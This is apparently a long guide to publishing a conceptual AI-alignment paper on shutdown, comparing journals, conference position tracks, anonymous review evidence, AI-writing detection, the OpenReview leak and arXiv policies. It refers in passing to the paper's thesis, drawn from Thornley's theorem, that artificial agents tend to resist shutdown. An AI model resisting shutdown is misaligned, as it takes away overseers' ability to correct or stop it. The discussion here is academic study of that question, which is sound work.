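That is sixteen months, a little longer than the rule-of-thumb estimate of 420 to 449 days for journals. About 42% of papers would still not have been accepted after three attempts. As with journals, strong papers would do better and weak ones much worse.

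The estimate may also be too optimistic for a conceptual paper. ICLR's 2027 call for papers doesn't mention position papers, so the shutdown paper would have to compete in the general programme, where the closest subject area is "societal considerations including fairness, safety, privacy". An author who skips ICLR has two deadlines a year, so the same calculation gives 119 + 3 × 183 = 668 days, or 22 months.

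An author who wants to meet every deadline also has hardly any time to revise. ICML's decisions come out on 3 May 2027, and if NeurIPS repeats its 2026 dates, its abstracts will be due on 4 May and its full papers on 6 May. Authors have even less time between NeurIPS and ICLR. In 2026, ICLR abstracts were due six days before NeurIPS announced its decisions, and full papers one day after. A sensible author would start revising when the NeurIPS reviews arrive in July, before learning whether the paper has been rejected.

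The known decision date is still very useful to some people. An author who sends a paper to ICML in January can tell a hiring committee or funder that a decision will come at the start of May, which no journal can promise. Authors can also share their argument while they wait, because the conferences let them post preprints. Formal publication takes longer. PMLR's *Proceedings of the 43rd International Conference on Machine Learning* (2026) came out on 29 September, eight months after ICML's paper deadline of 28 January and eleven weeks after the meeting.

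### The position paper tracks

Conceptual work usually enters these conferences through a position track. ICML opened the first of the two main position tracks for its 2024 meeting. Wagstaff (2023), in *ICML 2024 Call for Position Papers*, told authors that reviewers would mainly judge whether a paper offered "a compelling perspective that warrants greater exposure". Papers also had to meet ordinary standards of scholarship, but a reviewer who doubted a paper's conclusion could apparently still recommend it because people ought to hear the argument.

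By 2026 ICML wanted every position paper's title to start with "Position:" and every position paper to include a section on alternative views. ICML's *2026 position papers* include one about AI alignment and one about forecasts by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The second fits an S-shaped curve to METR's data and puts the point where growth starts to slow in the past, while METR's own fit had put it far in the future. The new fit is meant to show how much such forecasts depend on the choice of curve, and isn't offered as a forecast itself. The paper is fairly similar in kind to the shutdown paper, which also bases its argument on other people's measurements.

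NeurIPS started its own track in 2025 and rewrote the criteria for 2026. It now asks for a central claim that the author can state in fewer than three sentences, a case for why the topic should interest machine learning researchers, and up to 250 words on why the paper belongs in this track. A section on counterarguments is optional. NeurIPS (2026) promised to put more weight on how well authors argue for a position and less on how much discussion it is likely to start. That should help philosophers, who are trained mostly in arguing for positions.

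The chairs may reject a position paper that clearly belongs in another track, and its author can't switch tracks afterwards. The shutdown paper can use Thornley's theorem to support a recommendation, as its author plans. But if she proved a substantial new theorem of her own, the chairs might decide that the paper belonged in the main track.

#### The first NeurIPS round

*Updates from the NeurIPS 2025 Position Paper Track* (Engelhardt and Gorman, 2025) reports 657 submissions and 140 desk rejections. The chairs rejected papers whose argument they had trouble following, whose format was wrong or whose title didn't match the argument. They also rejected many "semi-technical" papers, which presented the authors' own method and urged everyone to adopt it. At least two people looked at each rejected paper, and the chairs apologised for giving authors only a few words of explanation.

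After withdrawals, 496 papers remained, and NeurIPS (2025) accepted 40 of them, about 8%. The chairs had chosen to accept few papers and give each more publicity, and they admitted that some papers with high scores were rejected. At that rate, an author would need twelve or thirteen attempts on average, instead of the four implied by the one-in-four estimate. Submitting to every NeurIPS and ICML deadline, that would take about six years.

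The decisions were also late. About 35% of the track's reviewers didn't respond, and the chairs had to recruit emergency reviewers so that each paper got at least three reviews. NeurIPS (2025) rescheduled the decisions for 25 September, a week after the main track's. Submissions had also closed a week after the main track's, so authors in both tracks waited 126 days. But the extra week made authors miss ICLR's paper deadline, which was 24 September. The chairs expected this and emailed authors suggesting that they prepare their papers for other conferences before the decisions came out.

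In 2026 the position track moved to the main track's dates. Authors could discuss the reviews with reviewers, a step the 2025 chairs had replaced with a survey. Reviewers who were late with a position paper risked having the reviews of their own papers withheld, whichever track those papers were in. The chairs also meant to bring the position track's acceptance rate closer to those of the other tracks. Nobody can yet check whether they did, because NeurIPS's regular posts about the 2026 meeting through the autumn, up to *MLRC 2026* (2026), did not report how many position papers it had accepted.

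### AI-written position papers

The 2026 track required humans to write the paper, a rule that hundreds of authors were found to have broken. Authors could use AI freely in the research, but only for copy-editing or similarly minor changes in the writing. They had to state how they had used it, and reviewers had to promise not to use it to write their reviews.

The chairs, who include the philosopher Seth Lazar, gave a reason that applies especially to argumentative work. AI text is often slick but can drift from what the authors meant, and reviewers have to do the checking the authors skipped. A badly worded paragraph in an experimental paper may leave the results intact, but in the shutdown paper a small change of wording can turn "agents will tend to resist" into a claim the theorem doesn't support.

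NeurIPS (2026) checked the 969 submissions with Pangram, a commercial detector. Pangram splits a paper into passages of 250 to 350 words and flags each passage it rates more than 75% likely to contain AI text. The paper's score is the percentage of its passages that are flagged. Pangram gave 273 papers (28.2%) a score of 100%. In 2025 the figure for the same track was 8.2%, and none of a set of conference papers from 2022, before ChatGPT, scored 100%.

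A score of 100% doesn't mean that AI wrote every word, since one passage can mix human and AI sentences. The chairs therefore ran the detector again on passages of about 100 words, and the share of papers with a perfect score fell to 2.16%. They used the new scores to set the penalties:

| Score on the shorter passages | Other condition | Outcome | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | None | Desk rejection | 77 |
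| 80% or more | An author had several solo papers, at least one of them above this score, or another desk rejection | Desk rejection | 79 |
| 50% or more | The authors denied using AI or left the declaration out | Desk rejection | 22 |
| 80% to 90% | None | Desk rejection unless the authors could show their own work | 123 |

The chairs desk-rejected 178 papers. The 123 borderline cases had until 15 June to produce a version history, with one checkpoint before the use of AI and one straight after, and to show that the AI had added nothing of substance. That left between 668 and 791 papers, before any rejections on other grounds.

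This procedure probably let through more AI-written papers than it wrongly rejected. When the chairs tested ten ChatGPT papers, only seven reached 90% on the shorter passages. In another trial, the detector flagged none of the permitted uses, such as proofreading, but that trial used ten short samples, far too few to rule out an occasional false alarm. An author who uses no AI would be wise to keep dated drafts.

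Other conferences are relaxing their rules on AI-generated text. FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, banned it in 2026. *Preparing for FAccT 2027* (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026) announced that authors may now use AI to create content if they disclose it and take full responsibility for the paper. A draft that breaks the rules at NeurIPS could therefore be acceptable at FAccT, so an author who may need to submit to several conferences has to follow the strictest one's rules.

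### Submitting twice, and workshops

NeurIPS also bars authors from sending the same paper to its main track and its position track, and may desk-reject it from both. ICML says its position track has followed the main conference's dual-submission rules since at least 2025. If the shutdown paper goes to ICML in January, it therefore cannot go to BJPS until 3 May. If ICML rejects it, the author has about three days to choose between NeurIPS, which would hold the paper until late September, and a journal, which might desk-reject it within two weeks.

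Meanwhile, she can submit to workshops, which are small meetings on one subject attached to a conference. NeurIPS (2026) chose 102 workshops from 454 valid proposals, and each publishes its own call for papers. NeurIPS suggested 29 August as the submission deadline and required workshops to send decisions by 29 September, a month later, which is about as fast as refereeing gets in this field. An author could submit a paper to a non-archival workshop while the main conference was still considering it, if the workshop's rules allowed it.

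Some workshops suit philosophers better than the main programme does. In *Call for Papers*, Muandet (2026) invited researchers in philosophy of science and decision theory to an ICML workshop on reasoning about "unknown unknowns", with a deadline of 24 April for a meeting in July. The workshop would have informed readers for the first premise of the shutdown paper. Hiring committees probably value a workshop acceptance much less than a conference paper, but the author can hear objections in person.

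### A machine learning journal without deadlines

*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) takes submissions all year, so there is no wait for a deadline. The conferences' own figures leave out this wait because they start counting at the deadline. For a paper finished on a random day, the average wait is about 62 days for the next of the three conference deadlines and about 108 days for the two position tracks. The shutdown paper's wait was 18 days, shorter than either average.

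An author who chooses TMLR over a conference gives up the fixed decision date. TMLR has no meeting to plan for, so a slow reviewer can hold up a paper there, as at any journal. TMLR's blog covers its policies and prizes but has no yearly statistics like those BJPS publishes (TMLR 2026). Without an average time to decision, nobody can say whether TMLR is quicker than a conference for a typical paper.

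An author who chooses TMLR may still be able to present at a conference. Since October 2025, selected TMLR papers have been eligible for presentation at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, and NeurIPS (2026) picked 64 for its December meeting. Their subjects include robot learning, object detection and faster sampling from generative models. A paper on decision theory and shutdown would be an unusual submission, so its author should probably ask an editor first.

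TMLR is also short of reviewers. In June 2026 its editors announced yearly limits on submissions per author because the number of papers was growing so fast. In July they began adding one AI-generated review to each paper's human reviews. The AI review covers only whether the work is sound. One editor-in-chief, Nihar Shah, picked ten papers that he expected to desk-reject and invited their authors to discuss them. Most couldn't answer basic or technical questions about their own work.

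### More papers than reviewers

The conferences have the same shortage on a larger scale. Submissions to NeurIPS rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, and the chairs had to appoint many area chairs who had never done the job at NeurIPS. ICML 2026 had more than 24,000 papers and 17,000 reviewers. At three reviews per paper, each reviewer would have to write more than four reviews on average.

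Growth in submissions can lead to more growth. ICML's chairs describe a cycle in which hurried or inexperienced reviewers give erratic scores, and authors respond by submitting more borderline papers, hoping some will be accepted by luck. These papers take up more reviewing time, which presumably makes the scores more erratic. For 2026, the chairs asked authors with several submissions to rank their own papers, so that the chairs could look more closely at reviews that disagreed with the ranking.

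Many reviewers use AI. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports an experiment at ICML 2026 that randomly assigned some reviewers to either a complete ban on large language models or a policy that allowed limited help from them. The policy made almost no difference to scores or final decisions, though reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5% to 7% longer. However, 22.5% of the survey respondents under the ban said they had used a model. Because the experiment compared policies rather than AI use, and many reviewers ignored the ban, it can't settle whether AI help changes a reviewer's judgement.

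The chairs punished some of the violations. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) explain in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that ICML desk-rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because 506 reviewers connected with them had broken the rules on AI. These reviewers were serving because they or their co-authors had submitted papers to the conference. ICML requires authors to nominate a qualified reviewer for each paper, and an author with four or more papers has to serve in some role. An author can therefore have a paper rejected because of a co-author's conduct as a reviewer, whatever the paper's merits.

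ICLR's organisers have tried persuasion as well as quotas. In their 2027 call, they ask experienced authors to send their "slow science" rather than projects they can now finish in half the time. They also warn newcomers that every submission stays public under its authors' names, even if it is rejected.

Language processing conferences have gone furthest. Their shared reviewing service, ACL Rolling Review, received about 17,000 submissions in May 2026, 38% of them from authors with no publication record it could find. Its *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026), which took effect in October, limits the service to as many papers as its reviewers can handle. Authors must provide a qualified reviewer or chair with each submission, or the paper enters a lottery for whatever capacity is left. A philosopher writing alone, with no publications in the field, would probably end up in the lottery.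 If ICML or NeurIPS copied this policy, the shutdown paper's author would still know the decision date but not whether anyone would review the paper.

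## What anonymous refereeing hides and what it achieves

Once a referee agrees to read the shutdown paper, the author's name may affect the report. In most experiments, papers get better reviews when referees see a well-known author's name. Hiding the name removes part of that advantage, even though referees can often guess who wrote the paper.

| Venue | Do referees know the author? | Do the people who decide? | Does the author know the referees? | What the public learns |
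|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triple-anonymous journal (BJPS) | No | No | No | The author's name, on publication |
| Double-anonymous journal (*Philosophy of Science*) | No | Usually | No | The author's name, on publication |
| Double-anonymous conference (ICLR) | No | Area chairs don't | No | Authors' names and all reviews after the decisions, even for rejected papers |
| Single-anonymous venue (the NeurIPS Creative AI track) | Yes, from the start | Yes | No | The author's name, on publication |
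| Alignment Forum | Commenters see the account name at once | Yes, the account name | Yes, their account names | The same as everyone else, at once |

Most philosophy journals are double-anonymous, according to *Critical Contextual Empiricism for Busy People*, a philosophy paper on how scientists argue. Authors and referees at these journals don't know each other's names, but the editor knows the author's, so a well-known name could save a paper from desk rejection. On a forum, a pseudonym hides the author's legal name from everybody, but the account soon gains a reputation among regular readers.

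### Taking the author out of the paper

BJPS tells authors to refer to their own work as though someone else had written it. They must also delete the whole acknowledgements section, not just empty it, and remove any "thanks to X" in a footnote. Hannon, the journal's deputy editor, writes in *How to Anonymise Your Paper* that some authors forget to remove their own name, and that this happens far more often than one might expect.

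Her other example is the author who blanks out a citation but keeps the "I", as in "In (XXXX, 2014), I argued for", followed by the memorable name of a position. Anyone qualified to referee the paper probably knows who argued for that position. A professor quoted in Daily Nous' *Self-Citation and Anonymous Review* (2018) makes the same complaint. If the shutdown paper were Thornley's, he should write "Thornley (2024) proves" and leave the reference in, because any philosopher working on shutdown would cite that work. He should also check the PDF's properties, which may contain his name.

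The rules for a conference paper are similar. Authors leave their names and institutions out of the PDF, and ICLR's template prints a placeholder where the names would go. Some projects are too recognisable for this to work, such as a large and famous software system. The shutdown paper has no software or laboratory to identify its author, but its thesis is distinctive, and philosophers often present a paper at several departments before submitting it. The people most likely to referee it are also the most likely to have heard the talk. Presenting the paper at a workshop to get early objections therefore reduces the author's anonymity, as does posting a preprint.

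Referees can also search for an author's identity online. In Leiter Reports' *How blind is “blind review” a grad student wonders?* (2015), a graduate student reported that every journal submission was followed by a new visit to the student's online academic profile. The student couldn't know who the visitor was, but the timing was suspicious.

How often referees identify the author varies by field. *Double-anonymous review is an effective way of combating status bias* (Fox 2023) reports a survey of reviewers at the journal *Functional Ecology*. About 60% knew or suspected who the anonymous authors were, and 90% of their guesses were at least partly right, so slightly more than half of the reviewers identified an author. They relied on clues such as the research site, the species and the references. *The role of author identities in peer review* (Shah 2023) reports that most reviewers at a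 2023 theoretical computer science conference said they couldn't guess. Papers at that conference are closer to Thornley's theorems than ecology papers are.

Language models may make it easier to guess who wrote a paper. Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, gave Qwen2.5-72B the title and abstract of a paper and the names of five researchers in the area, one of whom had written it. The model ranked the true author first 42% of the time. Twenty graduate researchers, judging five papers each, did so 11% of the time. Random guessing would score 20%, so the model did about twice as well as chance and the humans, oddly, did worse than chance.

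The result also depends on the candidates. When Gloire and Mitra picked researchers whose work overlapped more closely, the model's shortlist averaged 2.78 of the five names and contained the true author about 51% of the time, compared with about 56% for a random shortlist of that length. A real referee would also have to come up with the five names. But the experiment used older models, to make sure they hadn't memorised the papers, and a current model with web search could well do better.

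### The OpenReview leak

Anonymity at conferences also depends on software. ICLR, NeurIPS and many other conferences review papers on OpenReview, a website that stores the names of each paper's authors, reviewers and area chair. In November 2025 a bug let outsiders retrieve those names.

The organisers of ICLR heard about the bug at 10:09 a.m. on 27 November, and OpenReview fixed it an hour later. By then somebody had copied the names attached to more than ten thousand papers, about 45% of the conference, and the list was circulating online. The next morning the organisers found that one person had posted comments naming the reviewers of 600 papers. Outsiders harassed reviewers and offered some of them bribes, and there were reports of authors and reviewers trying to collude.

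The bug had existed for about three weeks, since the start of the discussion between authors and reviewers, and people may have been exploiting it since 11 November. ICLR couldn't tell which reviewers had changed their scores for honest reasons, so it restored every review and score to its state before the discussion, froze the discussion and gave each paper a new area chair. The new chairs had to read what the authors and reviewers had written and work out how the discussion would probably have ended. ICLR considered starting again with new reviewers, but decided this would create too much work and disrupt other conferences.

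An author who had persuaded a sceptical reviewer in those weeks lost the higher score and had to hope that the new chair would find the replies convincing too. Decisions still came out in late January as planned. ICLR later wrote that acceptance seemed to track reviewers' opinions much as it had in earlier years. That is reassuring about the conference as a whole, but it can't show that any particular paper got the same decision as it would have without the leak.

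Other conferences suffered less. In its *Statement from ARR and EACL 2026 Organizers re OpenReview data leakage* (2025), ACL Rolling Review reported replacing chairs on nine papers and promised new reviewers for resubmitted papers whose previous reviewers' names had leaked. ACL, the association that runs the language processing conferences, threatened anyone who used the names with desk rejection and bans of several years. ICLR banned the person who had spread the names, and it rejected papers by members who had taken part in the collusion or harassment. The NeurIPS foundation gave OpenReview $500,000 for more staff and better security (*Supporting Our Community’s Infrastructure*, 2025). These measures make another leak less likely or less useful, but conferences still need a central record of who reviewed what, if only to keep people from reviewing their friends.

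### Experiments with authors' names

The best-known experiment on anonymous reviewing in computer science took place at WSDM 2017, a conference on web search and data mining. Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, randomly divided the reviewers into two groups, only one of which could see authors' names and affiliations. Each of 500 papers went to two reviewers from each group. The researchers used the scores from the group without names as a measure of each paper's quality, then checked whether reviewers who saw the names favoured some authors more than those scores would predict.

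When reviewers could see the names, a famous author multiplied a paper's odds of a positive review by 1.63, a top university by 1.58, and a top company (Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook) by 2.10. For a paper with a 25% chance of a positive review, a famous author would raise that chance to about 35% and a top company to about 41%. Reviewers who saw the names gave almost the same scores on average as those who didn't, so the names seem to have shifted approval from some authors to others.

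The WSDM experiment has two main limits. Reviewers had some say in which papers they reviewed, and those who saw names favoured papers from top institutions, so a paper's two pairs of reviewers may have differed in more than whether they saw the names. The experiment also stopped before the reviewers discussed the papers, so we can't tell from it how many final decisions would have changed because reviewers saw the names.

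*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) avoided self-selection by using a single finance paper. Its authors were Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate with about 54,000 citations, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher with 42. They worked at the same institute, and nobody had presented the paper or posted it online. The editor of a finance journal invited about 3,300 people to review it. In the cleanest comparison, the invitations named no author, and the manuscript showed Smith's name, Inoua's name or no name.

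| Name on the manuscript | Reports | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | 102 | 22.6% | 58.8% |
| None | 110 | 48.2% | 23.6% |
| Inoua | 101 | 65.4% | 9.9% |

These differences compound when a journal uses more than one referee. Suppose an editor invites a revision only if neither of two referees recommends rejection, and the referees judge independently. The paper would then be invited for revision about 60% of the time under Smith's name, 27% with no name and 12% under Inoua's.

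That probably exaggerates what an ordinary unknown author would lose. Few authors compete with a Nobel laureate, and the experiment used only one paper. Many single-anonymous journals also name the author in the invitation, and people who agreed to review a paper by Inoua were milder than people who agreed without knowing the author. Once Huber and colleagues allowed for this, Inoua's disadvantage compared with anonymous review was no longer statistically significant, while Smith's advantage still was. Smith's name also helped to recruit referees. Of the people who replied to an invitation, 38.5% accepted when it named him and 30.7% when it named nobody.

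*Functional Ecology* ran a larger trial with real submissions between 2019 and 2022. It received 3,739 papers and sent 1,432 to referees, choosing at random whether the referees saw the authors' names. Authors from richer countries did better when the referees knew who they were, while authors from poorer countries did about equally well either way. Women and men fared about the same under both systems.

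More than half of the reviewers in that trial could identify an author, but hiding the names still made a large difference. Fox, who helped run the trial, concludes that imperfect anonymity is worth having. Reviewers were also slightly more willing to accept anonymous papers, which cut the average time to a decision by about 3.5 days. Fox advises journals against making anonymity optional, because the authors who benefit from being named are the least likely to hide their names.

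In an earlier trial at the *American Economic Review*, which Tomkins and colleagues describe, authors at middle-ranking institutions did better when referees saw their names, but those at the highest- and lowest-ranking institutions did about equally well either way. *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias* found little such bias in reviews of abstracts. A visible name usually helps a prominent author, but how much it helps varies widely.

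### Smaller effects at ICLR

Two studies from 2026 look for the same effect at ICLR, where reviewers don't see authors' names but can sometimes find them through a preprint. Both compare papers that had a preprint with papers that didn't. This is weaker than an experiment because authors decide whether to post a preprint.

In *Who Pays for Open Review?*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 18,000 submissions to ICLR 2026. Ratings rose with the prestige of the authors' institutions for papers with and without preprints, which might only mean that researchers at prestigious institutions write better papers. But ratings rose more steeply for papers with preprints. The extra rise from the least to the most prestigious institutions was 0.06 to 0.19 points on a ten-point scale. This difference mattered most near the borderline, where a fraction of a point can decide whether a paper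 is accepted. Authors with preprints also tended to come from more prestigious institutions, and Zhao and colleagues treat their estimate as an upper limit.

They then asked five language models to review 600 of the papers, varying only a line that described the author. Four of the models scored a paper 0.2 to 0.6 points higher when the author was described as a well-known senior researcher than as someone less established. A conference that uses AI reviewers should therefore keep authors' names out of the prompt, which is easier than hiding them from human reviewers.

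Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki (2026), in *Bias at the Borderline*, studied 10,416 ICLR papers whose borderline scores left the decision to the area chair. Among papers with the same scores, area chairs accepted those with no author from a top-25 institution 3.4 percentage points less often than the others when there was a preprint. Without a preprint, the gap was 0.2 points.

An area chair might still have good reasons for such decisions, since a paper can have merits that its scores miss. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore compared later citations of accepted papers with the same scores. If the chairs had held less prestigious authors to a higher standard, those authors' papers should have been cited more, but they were cited less. The chairs may have used a prestigious institution as a clue to quality, and the clue may even have been fairly accurate, though citations are a poor measure of this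 because prestige also increases citations. Double-anonymous reviewing is supposed to remove that clue even if it is accurate.

The overall gap at equal scores passed the researchers' strictest statistical test for 2026, at 2.8 points, but not for 2019 to 2025. In 2026, the year of the leak, authors' names were circulating online and the new area chairs had to rely more than usual on their own judgement, so that year's figure may not reflect a normal year. The leak matters less for the ratings Zhao and colleagues used, because ICLR had restored them to their state before the discussion.

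### The evidence from philosophy

None of these experiments used philosophy papers, and there seems to have been no randomised trial at a philosophy journal. Lee and Schunn surveyed editors of general philosophy journals, but the reviews and decisions they analysed came from a 2007 cognitive science conference. Most of the other evidence is anecdotal. Daily Nous retells a story in which the philosopher Jonathan Jenkins Ichikawa submitted a paper to a double-anonymous journal and learned that the editor, who knew his name, planned to review it himself.

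The effect of a name could be larger in philosophy than in finance or ecology. Philosophers have no agreed measurement to settle disagreements about an argument, so a referee has more room to give a respected author the benefit of the doubt. The referee may see depth in an obscure step that would seem confused in a student's paper. But the effect could also be smaller, because a philosophy paper contains nearly everything a referee needs to check it, while a referee in ecology has to trust that the authors collected their data properly. Nobody has measured which of these differences matters more.

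### Hiding the referees, and what anonymity loses

Hiding referees' names from authors is a separate choice from hiding authors' names from referees, and the arguments for each are different. Referees' anonymity mainly protects junior referees. A philosopher without a permanent job who recommends rejecting a senior colleague's paper may need that colleague's goodwill a year later. The harassment after the OpenReview leak shows that retaliation is a risk. Fox adds that fewer people agree to review for journals that name their referees, and philosophy journals already struggle to find enough referees.

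The drawback of anonymity is that a referee can write a careless or hostile report without losing any reputation, because only the editors know who wrote it. *A multi-disciplinary perspective on emergent and future innovations in peer review* describes a study in which signed reviews were more courteous and of higher quality than unsigned ones. They also took longer to write and were more likely to recommend publication, perhaps because the referees were afraid of giving offence.

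*Disparities in Peer Review Tone and the Role of Reviewer Anonymity* (2025) found that anonymous referees were warmer towards some groups of authors, including women and authors with Western affiliations, and that these differences shrank when referees gave their names. Authors from less prestigious institutions still got more criticism. The referees always knew who the authors were, so the study can't show what naming referees would do at a double-anonymous journal. Fox thinks there is little evidence that naming referees improves their reports. A journal could instead publish the reports without naming the referees, as NeurIPS does for accepted papers, so that readers can at least see which reports are bad.

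Referees also lose some context when they don't know who the author is. In 2011 the American Economic Association announced that it would end double-blind review, partly because referees couldn't spot conflicts of interest. The planned journal Alignment plans to show authors' names. Conflicts matter for the shutdown paper's second premise, since an employee of an AI company has an interest in whether its models resist shutdown. But an editor or a member of the journal's staff could check for conflicts without telling the referees the author's name. It is harder to make up for hiding the author's record. A referee who can't follow a proof, for instance, may want to know whether the author usually gets proofs right.

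As a compromise, the conference that Shah studied hid the authors' names until reviewers had submitted their reports, then revealed the names and let reviewers revise. Reviewers changed the overall score in 7.1% of reviews, and the changes were almost unrelated to the rank of the authors' institutions. This seems like a good arrangement for conceptual papers, because the referee has to commit to a view of the argument before learning whose it is.

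### Partisanship about philosophical approach

A referee who doesn't know who wrote a paper can still see what kind of philosophy it contains, and can favour some kinds over others. *Pluralism and Peer Review in Philosophy* (Katzav and Vaesen 2017) argues that journals have moved towards stricter anonymity without addressing this partisanship. Its main historical example is *Mind*, whose editor G. E. Moore began around 1924 to favour some of the approaches then thriving in Britain over others. British idealism, some of whose adherents held that reality is ultimately mind-like, was among the approaches he disfavoured, and hiding authors' names would not have helped the idealists.

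According to Katzav and Vaesen, leading journals now expect a particular style of rigour and clarity, in which papers aim at correct answers, argue against opponents and use a fairly standard set of logical and technical terms. They argue that this matters even if it is what the readers of *Mind* want, because such journals influence jobs and funding for many philosophers who don't share these standards, including those who work on African or continental philosophy.

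Katzav and Vaesen's most controversial claim is that journals should treat all standards of acceptance as epistemically equal. They start from persistent disagreement among philosophers, who haven't shown that any approach reliably answers philosophical questions, and conclude that journals have no good reason to prefer one. They suggest that journals make their editorial boards more varied, use public review, publish referees' reports with the articles, and reject around 60% of papers instead of more than 90%.

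Readers of Daily Nous' *Quality Control, Methodological Bias, and Persistent Disagreement in Philosophy* objected to equal standards. One asked whether a journal would have to respect the standard that papers should cite the actor John Stamos. Another argued that philosophy can succeed without producing agreement, by working out which positions are possible, and that careful argument is good for this. A third suggested that Moore may have rejected idealist papers because they were badly argued, and pointed out that philosophers have at least ruled out some answers. Others thought dissatisfied authors should start their own journals, although a new journal can't offer the prestige a job candidate needs.

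The Stamos objection seems right, since disagreement about which approach is best doesn't make every approach equally good. But Katzav and Vaesen don't need all approaches to be equally good to show that anonymity doesn't reduce partisanship about approach. Anonymity may also work less well for unconventional authors. Daily Nous quotes a philosopher who considers anonymous review a privilege of mainstream work in a conventional voice. If only three people write in a certain way about a topic, a referee can recognise them without seeing a name.

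An alignment argument that began on a forum may rely on imagined future scenarios, rough probabilities and vocabulary that few philosophers use. A philosophy referee may dislike all of this and can probably guess from it which community the author comes from. Rewriting the argument in terms of preferences and prospects, as Thornley did, will probably help an unknown author more than removing every trace of her name.

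### Unknown and well-known authors

If the shutdown paper's author is little known, she should prefer venues that hide her name. Triple-anonymous journals offer the most protection. She also has reason to avoid single-anonymous conferences outside her own field. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* compared 71 computer science conferences and found that newcomers to a conference wrote a smaller share of its papers if referees could see authors' names. The comparison was observational, so other differences between the conferences may explain part of the gap.

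An anonymous paper can also benefit from a wrong guess about who wrote it. Few people have proved theorems about shutdown buttons, so a referee who receives a careful extension of Thornley's work may assume that Thornley wrote it. A wrong guess can also hurt a good paper, if the referee attributes it to someone whose earlier papers were weak.

A well-known author has less to gain from anonymity and may be worse off with it. If the result for Smith's finance paper applied to her work, hiding her name would roughly double the share of referees who recommend rejection. The loss would probably be smaller, because referees can easily recognise a prominent philosopher working on alignment from the argument. She may still prefer an anonymous venue if she wants to know whether the argument persuades people who aren't already inclined to trust her.

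For a hiring committee or funder, a paper's acceptance is weaker evidence that its argument is good if the referees saw a famous author's name. If the author was unknown, the committee or funder has little reason to discount an acceptance from a venue that showed names, because her name is unlikely to have helped.

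## Posting a preprint before review

A preprint lets people read a paper long before publication, but it also lets referees find out who wrote it. On the journal timetable above, people could read the shutdown paper 445 days earlier if its author posted a preprint on the day she finished it. Most of the venues she would consider allow this, and early posting probably has only a small effect on a paper's chances of acceptance. Deciding where to post is now harder than deciding whether to post, because arXiv, the preprint server that most machine learning researchers use, has tightened its rules several times since late 2025.

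### What journals and conferences allow

BJPS lets authors archive a paper or otherwise make it public before submitting it, but warns that this slows the review by making it harder to find qualified referees who don't know who wrote it. Nobody has published the size of the delay. Finding referees for a typical BJPS paper took at most about 18 days in 2024, so even if a preprint doubled that time, it would add only two or three weeks to each search.

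Other philosophy journals set their own rules. *Philosophical Studies* evidently had no objection to Thornley's preprint, since it accepted his paper a month after he posted it. On its *Submissions* page, a student philosophy journal at Boston College encourages authors to post preprints, because doing so can lead to useful exchanges and earlier citations. The journal also says there that a blog post doesn't count as prior publication, which matters for a paper that began on a forum. The planned journal Alignment intends to require preprints. Before posting, an author should check the rules of every journal on her list, including the ones she would try only after a rejection.

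In *To ArXiv or not to ArXiv*, Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022) reported that neither NeurIPS nor ICML banned preprints. NeurIPS still expects them, and its 2026 template on Overleaf has a "preprint" setting for papers going to arXiv. The two 2026 studies of prestige at ICLR show that it tolerates them too.

A preprint can also establish that an author had an idea first. In its FAQ, NeurIPS (2025) told authors to compare their work with earlier arXiv papers just as they would with published ones. They could leave out papers that appeared online after 1 March, which counted as concurrent. If NeurIPS keeps that date in 2027, anyone submitting a similar argument in May will be expected to address a shutdown paper posted in January, but not one posted in April.

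Some other conferences are stricter. CHIIR, a conference on how people search for and use information, allows named preprints at any time, but authors must disclose them to the chairs or risk a desk rejection. Rastogi and colleagues mention a computer vision conference that banned authors from advertising submissions on social media and a networking conference that banned preprints until acceptance.

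ACL tried a compromise for its language processing conferences. Authors could post a preprint until a month before the submission deadline. From then until the end of review, they could not post the paper, discuss it online or update an existing preprint. The rule was meant to stop prominent authors from gaining an advantage by revealing who they were.

Figures from ICML 2021 suggest that such a ban would achieve little. Authors posted 918 of that year's 1,934 preprints in the month before the deadline. Reviewers had already seen these papers 8.1% of the time, compared with 8.6% for papers posted earlier. If authors had posted a few weeks sooner to avoid a ban, reviewers would therefore have been about as likely to see their papers.

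ACL dropped the rule on 12 January 2024, with immediate effect. The same day, Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) learned that a conference had accepted *Estimating the Causal Effect of Early ArXiving on Paper Acceptance*, which questions the case for such bans. The paper had already been public as a preprint for more than six months, and they say they will probably never know whether it influenced ACL.

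### What arXiv accepts now

arXiv doesn't referee papers. Volunteer moderators check that a submission is a complete piece of research that would interest people in the field, and they don't give feedback. Until late 2025 they also let in position papers and review articles at their discretion, although neither was ever officially on arXiv's list of accepted types. The computer science section now takes these only after a journal or conference has refereed and accepted them, and authors have to supply proof, as The Decoder reported. arXiv's explanation was that AI had made such papers very easy to mass-produce. Acceptance at a workshop isn't enough, according to a passage from arXiv that a commenter quoted in a Hacker News thread started by dw64 (2025).

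The rule still appears to be in force. Gault (2026), a reporter at 404 Media, included it in an October account of arXiv's measures against AI-written papers. The rule covers only computer science, but arXiv has said it may do the same in other fields if they receive a similar influx.

Ordinary research papers are exempt, including those about the social effects of technology. A conceptual alignment argument could count as either a research paper or a position paper. The journal version of the shutdown paper looks like a research article, since it applies a theorem to artificial agents and draws a conclusion about what they will tend to do, although a moderator might disagree. If the author rewrites it as a position paper, arXiv won't take it until a venue has accepted it, which for ICML 2027 means 3 May at the earliest. An author planning for a position track therefore can't count on arXiv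 for early readers.

arXiv's *Policies for specific content types* rules out most opinion pieces, proposals for future research and very short work. An essay recommending a research programme on shutdown would probably be rejected as a proposal for future research. But a philosopher with a single objection to someone else's arXiv paper can post it as a comment, which doesn't have to be a complete paper, and the original authors may post a reply.

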